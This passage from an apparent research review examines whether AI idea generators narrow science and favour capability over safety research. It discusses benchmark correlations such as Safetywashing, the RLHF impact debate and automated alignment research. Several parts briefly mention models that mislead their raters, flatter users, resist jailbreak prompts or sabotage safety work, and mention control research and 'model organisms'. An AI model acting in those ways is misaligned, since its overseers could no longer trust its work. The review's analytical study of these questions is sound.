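| Share of next year's leading keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The breadth of AI ideas was about 7.5% lower than that of human papers. The gap appeared in computer science and every other field except mathematics. An earlier version of the study, which covered only papers from three large AI conferences, found the same pattern, so the evidence extends to research on AI itself.

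The second measure compared AI ideas with later human papers that cited at least one of the seeds. The AI ideas were about a fifth closer to the seeds than these papers were. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents, because Tang and Yang asked them to build on five papers, whereas a human author may cite one of the five only in passing. Human authors could also read work that appeared after the seeds, while the agents could search only earlier literature. Agents with a search tool produced ideas farther from the seeds than the single prompt did, which suggests that some of the gap reflects what the agents could read.

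For the third measure, Tang and Yang listed the most common 10% of keywords in each field's papers from the following year, then counted how many appeared in the AI ideas and how many in the human follow-ups. With a list of 200 keywords, the AI ideas would cover 57 and the human papers 73. A low score could mean that the agents failed to anticipate where the field was going, or that they proposed subjects nobody took up. The other two measures in the table support the first explanation, because the AI ideas stayed close to the seeds and to one another.

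The ideas differed from the seeds mainly in method. About 90% used a method that none of the five papers contained, but only 10.5% addressed a new research question. An agent that starts from a paper on altering viruses will therefore probably suggest another way to alter them rather than a different problem.

The open models in this experiment were fairly small, and stronger ones have appeared since. But the results for GPT-5.4, the most capable of the five models, give little reason to expect that better models will propose a wider range of ideas. Its ideas were in areas about as highly cited as those of the human follow-ups, yet they clustered more tightly than any other model's. Instructions may matter more than the model, since the agents in *IdeaTaste* covered far more tasks when they were given topics and could read one another's proposals.

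### Grant proposals

A narrow list of ideas has little effect until someone funds the work. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of AI in applications to two US funders, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used about 5,700 confidential proposals from two universities, including rejected ones, and the public summaries of about 131,000 awards.

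The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and used the changes in word frequency to estimate how much of each later abstract a language model had modified. They then ranked the abstracts by their average distance from everything the same agency had funded in the previous year.

Abstracts with more AI use were more similar to recently funded work. Awards at the 75th percentile of AI use ranked lower for distinctiveness than those at the 25th, by about five percentile points at the NSF and four at the NIH. Qian and colleagues compared proposals by the same investigator, so stable differences between scientists do not explain the result. But investigators may use AI more often for their more conventional projects, in which case the choice of project would explain both the AI use and the similarity.

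The same increase in AI use was associated with a chance of NIH funding about four percentage points higher, and with about 5% more papers from NIH awards in their first year or two. Most of the extra papers were not among the most highly cited. Qian and colleagues found no clear relation at the NSF between AI use and either funding success or the number of papers. They did not show that NIH reviewers favored proposals for resembling earlier ones, though such a preference would be one way for narrowing to reinforce itself.

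This is weaker evidence about recommenders than Tang and Yang's experiment. The method detects AI use from wording, so it would miss a scientist who took an idea from a chatbot but wrote it up unaided, and would count as a user someone who only had a chatbot polish the prose.

### What distances between texts can show

If language models make everyone write alike, embeddings might mistake similar prose for similar research. Qian and colleagues tested this by comparing their 2021 abstracts with the rewritten versions. The rewriting had changed the wording a great deal but not the science, and the average distinctiveness was almost the same, so style is an unlikely explanation for their result. This is also some reason to trust the result of Hao and colleagues, who used the same family of embedding models. Tang and Yang used a different one, after having a language model summarise every idea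 and paper in a common format.

The distances have no natural unit. A drop in breadth from 0.599 to 0.554 shows that ideas are more alike, but nobody can convert it into a number of neglected diseases or abandoned questions.

A more serious limitation for safety is that two texts can be close together and have opposite effects. A proposal to exploit a software flaw shares most of its vocabulary with a proposal to repair it. Texts with similar benefits can also be far apart, as with proposals to test sewage for new infections and to improve hospital ventilation, which both protect people from disease. Embeddings can therefore be used to measure whether a field has narrowed, but not whether it has become more dangerous.

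### Has science as a whole narrowed?

Studies of the whole literature give conflicting answers. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words and technical terms in random pairs of papers, using 2.5 million full texts from 2015 to 2025. In physics and mathematics, the average overlap hardly changed. In computer science, papers became steadily more alike, but the trend started long before ChatGPT and slowed slightly after 2021. The paper attributes the trend to the field's convergence on deep learning and, later, generative AI.

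Most of the apparent rapid convergence among biomedical papers after 2022 came from standard statements about licences, data and authors' contributions, which more journals had begun to print. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the decline in diversity. Because language models were spreading at the same time, a study that kept these phrases could easily have attributed the decline to AI.

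Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *More of the same?*, found that papers increasingly repeat recent work. They compared passages from about 26,000 papers in eight fields with a fixed-size sample of work from the previous five years, after filtering out much of the boilerplate. The share of text that closely resembled recent work averaged 0.43% from 2015 to 2020 and reached 1.34% in 2025. The number of matched passages that made essentially the same scientific claim rose from about 26 a year to 139. However, the increase began in 2021, before ChatGPT, and they do not claim to know the cause. Papers can also repeat one another's claims while the range of subjects stays the same.

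The clearest evidence against narrowing is *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), in which Zheng, Hong and colleagues followed 775,323 scientists, mostly in biomedical fields. The average scientist published in 2.3 fields in 2022 and 2.8 in 2025, about 16% above the earlier trend. Scientists whose prose showed stronger signs of AI also published across a wider range of fields. This was already true before 2023, but the gap then grew.

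Scientists can each broaden their work while their field narrows. If four biologists who study four different animals all take up the same machine-learning problem, each works on a wider range of subjects, but their work becomes more alike. However, Zheng and colleagues found that papers in the major fields were spread more evenly across about 3,000 topics after 2022, which is evidence against general narrowing.

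These results can be consistent with Hao and colleagues' if different tools have different effects. A program that learns from large datasets draws scientists to subjects that have them, while a chatbot that explains unfamiliar terms makes it easier to enter a new field. If so, AI tools influence the direction of science, but the effect is modest and depends on the tool. Recommenders that work from existing papers probably also narrow the range of subjects, because Tang and Yang found lower breadth with every framework they tried.

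### What narrowing means for safety

Suppose that $m$ projects move from subject B to the more popular subject A. If each project on A changes the risk to outsiders by $h_A$, and each project on B by $h_B$, the total risk changes by

$$\Delta R = m\,(h_A - h_B).$$

The same narrowing of research can lower the risk to the public, raise it or leave it unchanged, depending on which subjects gain and lose projects. Suppose a field has 70 projects on sewage tests, each of which removes one unit of risk, and 30 on altering viruses, each of which adds two. If AI tools shift ten projects from viruses to sewage tests, the more popular subject, risk changes by $10 \times (-1 - 2) = -30$ units. If the virus work had been the more popular subject, the same shift toward it would have added 30 units. If both subjects carried the same risk, the total would not change.

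The formula treats every project on a subject as equally important, but overlapping projects often aren't. An eleventh team studying a well-known mutation may add little danger, whereas losing the only team working on a particular defence could matter a great deal. Hao and colleagues note that overlap can help scientists replicate results and turn them into practical solutions, which is useful if the result is a vaccine.

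The subjects that gain may depend on the model. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two language models score the quality of published articles. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave higher scores to work on viruses, genes and cells and lower scores to work involving surveys, patients and students. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave relatively higher scores to machine learning. Differences in article quality could explain why one model scored some subjects higher, but not why the two models scored the same articles differently, so at least one of them must be biased. A preference for virus research could favour vaccines, dangerous experiments or both.

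Protective work might lose scientists more often than it gains them. If AI draws scientists to subjects with plenty of data, it may draw them away from accidents that have never happened and so have no records. None of these studies tested that possibility, and some protective work, such as disease surveillance, produces plenty of data.

Computer science research was already concentrating on deep learning before language models could recommend anything, and AI agents that stay close to existing papers would tend to continue that trend. But researchers who make AI systems more capable and researchers who try to make them safer both work on deep learning, so measuring how much their papers have in common cannot show which group benefits.

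## Can capability research be told apart from safety research?

A recommender can correct a tilt toward capability research only if it can tell capability research from safety research. That is hard when a project includes both, and researchers also disagree about what counts as safety research. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that some researchers define AI safety broadly but in practice limit it to catastrophic risks from future systems, or to the methods of safety engineering. Any count of safety papers depends on which definition is used.

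### Safety work that makes models more capable

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed a way to handle the mixed cases in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide for researchers who want to reduce catastrophic risk. Suppose a researcher tries to improve model A's score on a safety test. The result could be model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is safer and more capable. They call the extra capability in model C a *capabilities externality*. Unlike a safety externality, it is a change in what models can do, and its effect on the public may be good or bad. A more intelligent model makes fewer careless mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong goal.

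Truthfulness is one of their examples. A model can become more truthful by getting more facts right (accuracy), by stating its confidence correctly (calibration) or by not asserting what it holds to be false (honesty). Improving accuracy is ordinary capability research, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two. In a post for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that even honesty research could advance capabilities, because lie detectors might uncover hidden knowledge that developers could use to get more advanced work out of a model. Training a model to avoid power tends to make it less capable, since it usually leaves the model with fewer ways to reach a goal.

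Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend measuring how every new method affects both a safety score and a general capability score, such as image recognition accuracy. A method improves the balance between safety and capability if it raises safety more than ordinary progress would have. The most cautious researchers would look for methods that leave general capability almost unchanged. For example, more accurate image models tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar inputs, but some techniques improve this skill without raising accuracy.

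One objection is that researchers need more capable models to study some dangers at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require them, and that other people will advance capabilities anyway. The 2026 analysis *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* gives their reply some support. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to grade 477 safety papers and posts by how far each one's main result depended on advanced models. Only 2.7% needed a leading model to reach that result, though stronger models materially helped another 32.9%. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% needed a leading model. These figures cover only published work, so they leave out questions that nobody could yet study.

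### The test in *Safetywashing*

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024), published two years after the guide, tested how closely existing safety benchmarks follow general capability. The title refers to presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The scores form a table $B$ with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If $v$ is the list of weights, the models' capability scores are

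$$c = Bv.$$

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. A model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others.

The group then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks among $n$ models, the correlation is

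$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so $\rho = 1 - 24/120 = 0.8$, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and reversed rankings would give −100%.

In the table below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

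| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising strong models) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Rejecting common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
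| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the correlation between two capability benchmarks averaged 67.5%. By that standard, TruthfulQA and ETHICS are hard to distinguish from capability tests. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40% as low, and concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability.

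A benchmark's research area was a poor guide to whether its scores rise with general capabilities. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI are both machine ethics benchmarks, but their scores correlate with capabilities in opposite directions. This may be because ETHICS tests what a model knows about morality, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it behaves. Ren and colleagues advise measuring each benchmark's correlation instead of relying on that distinction.

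### What a high correlation proves

If scores on a safety benchmark correlate closely with capability, a developer can raise them just by building a bigger model, so a higher score is weak evidence that anyone has done safety research.

The correlation doesn't prove that the property is unimportant, or that research on it makes models more capable. It is measured across different models, whereas a project's effect is the difference its method makes to a single model. More capable models may reject more misconceptions, but researchers could still teach one model to reject them without improving its mathematics.

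The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting, shows how much this difference matters. If a model gives confidence $c$ to a group of answers and a fraction $p$ of them are right, its average squared error on that group is

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term measures calibration, and the second depends only on how often the model is right. A model that is 50% confident and right half the time scores $0 + 0.25 = 0.25$, while one that is 90% confident and right nine times in ten scores $0 + 0.09 = 0.09$. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second model gets a much better (lower) score because it is right more often. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier scores and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based on the first term alone. The Brier score may still work well for comparing two calibration methods on one model.

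Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to comparisons within one model, because such norms have tended to weaken as benchmarks become popular. They prefer benchmarks that exclude capability by design. Their argument is a good one for public leaderboards but weaker for a recommender, whose designers can choose which comparisons to use.

A high correlation can also be a reason to work on something else. If models will become more truthful as they get larger, safety researchers may achieve more by working on problems that stay the same or get worse with size. This would make truthfulness research less urgent, but it would not make it harmful.

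A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since random numbers would also have a low correlation. The strongly negative result for WMDP shows that more capable models contain more information that could help someone build a weapon. Overall risk can therefore rise even while models improve on many safety tests.

### Later tests

Newer studies support the main finding but also show how much the results depend on the choice of test. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Model rankings on ethics and bias benchmarks resembled rankings on capability benchmarks more than they resembled one another. The general pattern held for models released before and after October 2024.

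In one bias question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on this benchmark were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. Refusal tests were an exception, because models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, a trade-off that general capability doesn't explain. Desai and colleagues also found that the scoring method predicted similarity between benchmarks better than the subject did, especially when a language model did the scoring. Some apparent links between safety and capability may therefore come from how researchers score the answers.

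Even within one benchmark, the choice of score can change the conclusion. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined R-Judge, which asks models whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Its main score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. The main score is also seriously flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would get 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

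The samples are also small. The correlation Wang and colleagues found fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. *Safetywashing* used only 26 chat models. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 81% in a sample of that size is consistent with a true value between about 62% and 91%, and one of 33% is consistent with anything from slightly below zero to 64%. The real uncertainty is larger, because many of the models come from the same families. The test can identify benchmarks that closely follow capability, but it can't reliably rank those in the middle.

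Safety also has more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found three separate abilities. One factor explained 47% of the variation, and three explained 77%.

Tests of behaviour suggest that capability alone does little for safety. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which is based on human rights scenarios, rated Claude Opus 4.8 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability, by 0.71 points, but lower on avoiding harm, by 0.09 points. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily AI agents take dangerous actions, found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and capability, which it measured by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had used the same site, under its earlier name, as one of their tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what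 people want.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses votes of this kind to train models. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and those predictions serve as the reward for training the first model. Tong and colleagues' idea generator has the same structure, with citations instead of votes. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF to make models follow human intentions, and companies then used it to make chatbots that people wanted to use.

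In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on the method between 2017 and 2020, much of it at OpenAI. He argues that researchers had to build the simple solution before they could study its failures, such as a model that learns to mislead the people who rate it. The early work also laid the groundwork for several more ambitious proposals that need a model to learn from costly human judgements. He accepts that RLHF made AI more useful and so more profitable, but thinks companies would have adopted it anyway once they needed it. He guesses that his own work made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner. Holding the method back might also have let people underestimate AI for longer and made later change more abrupt.

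In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued against him that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, which had attracted far less public attention. On this view, safety researchers removed an obstacle that had kept language models from becoming a mass product. The critic said that ChatGPT then started a race between Google and Microsoft, and estimated that its effect equaled about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue more generally that users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them can make it more capable.

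The two sides disagreed mainly about what would have happened without RLHF. Christiano thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He and another commenter also credited the convenient chat format. The critic replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in early 2023, had apparently used the next best method and was too unreliable to sell. But that account of its training was an outsider's guess, and another commenter blamed poor training data. ChatGPT differed from its predecessors in several ways at once, so we can't tell from its success how much RLHF contributed.

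Christiano estimated that withholding ChatGPT would have delayed artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by one to four weeks. The critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks, with at least half of the delay due to RLHF. Neither gave a comparable number for the safety benefit. A third commenter argued that the work was neutral if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if not. Christiano answered that developing something earlier has effects of its own, and that the harm of acceleration has to be compared with the benefits.

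Christiano is right that evidence of acceleration can't by itself show that the work on RLHF was harmful overall. His critic has a strong case that the side effects were not small, despite the good intentions behind the work. Calling RLHF either "safety research" or "capability research" would hide their disagreement about the size of each effect.

### Critch's scores

In 2020 the researcher Andrew Critch published an early set of safety ratings for whole research areas. He rated ten areas by how much new work in them would reduce risks to humanity's survival, and by how neglected they were. He called the scores entirely subjective. He had formed most of his views over two years of work on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES), a report on those risks.

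| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (understanding how models work inside) | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Accountability | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| Computational social choice (methods for group decisions) | 7/10 | 5/10 |
| Fairness | 6/10 | 3/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 | 4/10 |
| Avoiding side effects | 4/10 | 5/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of decision-making) | 3/10 | 8/10 |
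| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2/10 | 4/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Robustness to changed conditions | 1/10 | 3/10 |

Preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, shares the lowest helpfulness score. Critch thought companies already had strong commercial reasons to build systems that understand their users and keep working when conditions change. He gave high scores to areas that could help society govern AI. For example, work on fairness can show that companies are technically able to meet a public demand, which makes the demand harder for them to reject.

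One safety researcher who summarised the ratings disagreed with how low they ranked preference learning and robustness relative to governance work. The researcher suspected that he or she and the rater might agree about companies' incentives but disagree about whether governments and other institutions would cope without special help. If so, the scores depend heavily on predictions about society, and two experts who understand a project equally well could still rate it differently.

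Each score also combines different reasons. Robustness research scored low partly because companies would pay for it anyway. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems to interact, scored low mainly because companies might use it to deploy fleets of machines that endanger people. A recommender could safely leave robustness research to companies, but it might need to warn users about the multi-agent work. Scores of 1 and 2 out of 10 don't show that difference. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly avoid this problem by rating importance, neglectedness and tractability separately, and describing the likely effect on capabilities in words.

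### Two estimates instead of one label

Suppose method P makes a model six points better at resisting misuse and leaves its general capability unchanged. Method Q improves both by six points, and method R improves only capability, also by six points. Labeling methods by whether they improve safety groups P with Q, and labeling them by whether they improve capability groups Q with R. Estimating the two effects separately distinguishes all three, with (safety, capability) scores of (6, 0) for P, (6, 6) for Q and (0, 6) for R.

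Reducing each pair to a ratio would lose information. Q has a ratio of 1, but so would a method that improved capability and safety by only one point each. P's ratio is undefined because its capability gain is zero. The safety estimate may also need several parts, since a model can get better at refusing dangerous requests while getting worse at answering harmless ones.

A recommender has to estimate a project's effects on safety and capability before anyone does the work. Its designers could train it on papers that report safety and capability scores for the same model with and without a new method. Theoretical work has no such scores, so experts would have to rate it, as Critch did, preferably giving their reasons separately. GPT-5.6 Sol's grading of 477 works shows that a language model can apply a written scale to a large literature, but it graded finished work and answered a different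 question.

Each estimate also needs a range, and should count only the change the project itself would cause. If a company would otherwise develop the same method a month later, the project's effect on capability is one month of earlier access, not the whole value of the method. Even with hindsight, informed people's estimates of how much RLHF accelerated capability progress differed by a factor of several. Estimates this rough could still separate P from R, but often could not settle whether a project like Q should rank above either.

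## Do recommenders favour AI capabilities over AI safety?

No published study appears to have measured the shares of capability and safety research in recommenders' output. The experiments on narrowing compared how varied the ideas were, not how they would affect AI systems. The case that recommenders favour capabilities therefore rests on indirect evidence about four possible causes: the literature that recommenders learn from, the use of citations as a reward, the ease of measuring capability gains, and the requests of the people who pay.

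A direct test would take little work, because researchers already use language models to sort published papers into safety work and other work. They could sort the computer science ideas from Tang and Yang's experiment in the same way. If 8% of the seed papers concerned safety but only 5% of the ideas did, the agents would have moved research away from safety. Equal shares would mean the agents had reproduced the field's existing priorities, whether or not those are good. People disagree about what counts as safety research, but a strict or loose definition would affect both shares, so the comparison would still be informative.

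### The volume of past literature

Safety is a small part of the AI research a recommender can read. *Still a drop in the bucket* (2025), an analysis by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, counted about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Output of safety articles grew by 312% over that period, but the rest of the field grew too. These figures are estimates, because the observatory defined safety very broadly and used a machine-learning classifier that produces some false positives. They also leave out articles published only in Chinese.

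The share of safety papers is higher at the leading conferences and has risen quickly. A 2026 project used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences, by title and abstract. Safety papers made up 0.3% in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only ICLR and ICML. The project classified fairness, truthfulness and reliability separately from safety, so a looser definition is unlikely to explain why its figure is higher than ETO's.

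If the designers of an idea generator chose its seed papers at random from the 2026 conferences, about 83 of every 1,000 would concern safety. Agents tend to stay close to their seeds, so a similar share of their ideas would probably concern safety too. The generator would then reproduce the current balance without making it worse.

Older papers are more of a problem. From 2019 to 2026, safety accounted for only 4.2% of accepted papers, about half its current share. A system that weighted every paper since 2019 equally would treat safety as a smaller subject than it is now. The same would happen to any fast-growing field, and designers could correct it by giving more weight to recent work.

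The literature also covers some kinds of safety research more than others. Of the 2,328 safety papers at these conferences, 657 were about interpretability and 457 about training models to behave as intended. Only nine were about control (preventing harm from a model that nobody can trust), and only five were about "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study the problem. Much of the work on control and model organisms appears in preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, which the project did not count. A recommender that reads only conference papers would rarely find it.

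A system that takes its subjects from past papers will probably suggest few safety ideas, because relatively few of those papers are about safety. This is weaker evidence that the system changes the balance between capabilities and safety research, apart from the lag from relying on older papers. The mix of past papers matters much less for a tool like Co-Scientist, where the user states the goal.

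### Citation rewards

Citations might be expected to hurt a small field, since fewer people work in it and can cite its papers. ETO's figures point the other way. The average safety article had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. If a designer drew seed papers in proportion to their citations, the share of safety papers would rise from 2% to

$$0.02 \times \frac{28}{16} = 3.5\%.$$

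However, a judge model learns from comparisons between papers, and a group of papers with a higher average citation count can still lose most of those comparisons. Suppose five safety papers have 2, 2, 2, 2 and 132 citations, an average of 28, and every other AI paper has 16. The safety papers would lose four comparisons out of five, so a judge trained on these pairs would learn to prefer the other papers.

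A few papers usually receive a large share of all citations, so this is a real possibility. A researcher could settle it by labelling the safety papers among the machine-learning papers in Tong and colleagues' public data, then counting how often they win when matched with other papers from the same subcategory and period.

The higher citation average for safety articles may be due to the prestige of the institutions that produce them, rather than to their topic. The largest producers are Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, whose papers might attract attention on any subject. American-affiliated authors contributed to 30% of all safety articles but 44% of the most cited ones. If prestige is the cause, a judge that sees only titles and abstracts could not observe it directly, but might still learn to associate safety topics with citations and so favour them for the wrong reason.

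On current evidence, citations are the least convincing of the four explanations for a tilt toward capabilities, but they could still influence which safety research a system proposes. About 98% of AI articles are on subjects other than safety, so a safety paper can gain many citations by being useful to researchers who work on those subjects. A safety method that also makes models more helpful has a larger potential audience than a study of why a model might deceive its developers.

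### Ease of measurement

An automated research loop works best when a program can score the result. Making training code run faster is a good example, because the program only has to time the code. Anthropic gives this task to each new model. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about three times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

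One safety researcher, Jan Wehner, has argued that this difference will cause most kinds of capability research to become ten times faster before safety research does. His forecast covers five areas of each. He rated every area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with a higher number meaning that AI could speed up the work more easily, and combined his ratings with those of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. If $x_k$ is an area's rating on factor $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight of that factor, the area's score is

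$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k x_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Capability areas averaged 6.45 and safety areas 5.21, a gap of 1.24. The last column of the table shows how much each factor contributes to that gap. Each contribution is the difference between the two groups' averages on that factor, multiplied by the factor's weight and divided by the total weight of 8.6.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capability average | Contribution to the gap |
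|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Limited more by labour than by computing power | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |

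Scores vary a good deal within each group. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, scored highest at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest at 4.04. Improving the algorithms for a model's initial training scored 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because progress there depends heavily on computing power.

Wehner's conclusion depends almost entirely on one factor, clear feedback. Without it, the gap would shrink from 1.24 to about 0.08, because the other advantages of capability research roughly offset its need for computing power. The gap would also disappear if the weight on computing power rose from 2.5 to about 5.4. Wehner says he is quite uncertain about the weights and spent about a week on the question.

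He raises other objections himself. More capable models might speed up every area at nearly the same time, in which case the order would matter little. Researchers might move from one area to another, and people might remain a bottleneck in some kinds of work. The scores also rank areas without giving dates, so they can't show whether safety research would lag by a month or by several years. The forecast explains why feedback could matter, but the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

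### Can models judge safety proposals?

Some of that evidence comes from a test of how well AI models evaluate proposed safety research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

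The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, a researcher who was strongly confident after discussion had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. To estimate how well an expert would do on this test, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. The scores agreed with the preferences 77% of the time.

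The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, narrowly better than chance. No other model did clearly better than chance. Fable 5 scored only 48% when it reasoned briefly, so longer reasoning seems to help, at least for that model. Some errors had little to do with the research. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also overrated proposals that closely answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this.

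The experts also had difficulty judging which of two proposals was better. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, about what chance would produce. After discussion, they agreed on 49% of all judgements and 68% of those that a researcher held with strong confidence, so discussion alone did not raise agreement.

Recordings of the discussions suggest that 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about the evidence, such as whether a technique would work on new models. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. Clearer text can reduce misreading, but the first two causes would remain even if everyone read carefully.

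These results make it hard to train a recommender on expert opinions about safety ideas. If a second expert would reverse nearly half of the labels, much of what the system learns will be noise. For proposals that answered the same question, keeping only confident judgments with a two-point gap in scores raised agreement to 83% but left only 18 pairs.

But *TASTE* does not include capability proposals, so it can't show that safety proposals are harder to judge. Models also agreed only partly with experts in *Ideation Arena*, which was not limited to safety, so some of the difficulty may apply to all research proposals. Capability researchers have an advantage mainly at the next stage, when they can run the experiment and see whether a score goes up.

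### When safety has a score

Safety researchers can sometimes do the same. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), gave teams of AI agents ten well-known problems to fix, including deception, flattery and obedience to disguised harmful requests. Each problem had three to five benchmarks. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier work, proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and shared the results. A separate program scored each trained model.

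If the original model scores $b$ on a benchmark where a perfect score is 1, and the trained model scores $s$, the method has closed a fraction

$$c = \frac{s-b}{1-b}$$

of the gap. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half of it. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closed 0.9 of the gap on one benchmark and 0.1 on another would score $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.3$, although the ordinary average is 0.5. A method that failed to improve any one of the benchmarks scored zero, and the evaluator rejected methods that clearly reduced general capability.

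For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The improvements also appeared on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

The contest favoured the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general capability. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that people can choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find, rather than as a direct comparison.

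The experiment also tested whether agents do better when a human chooses the direction. Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea and thirty from a direction the agents chose, and the two groups did about equally well. This result applies only to choices within a problem, because people had already decided that the agents would work on deception or flattery and had built the benchmarks that defined success.

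An earlier experiment gave agents a more open problem. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), studied how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one, which resembles the problem people would face in supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

$$PGR = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}.$$

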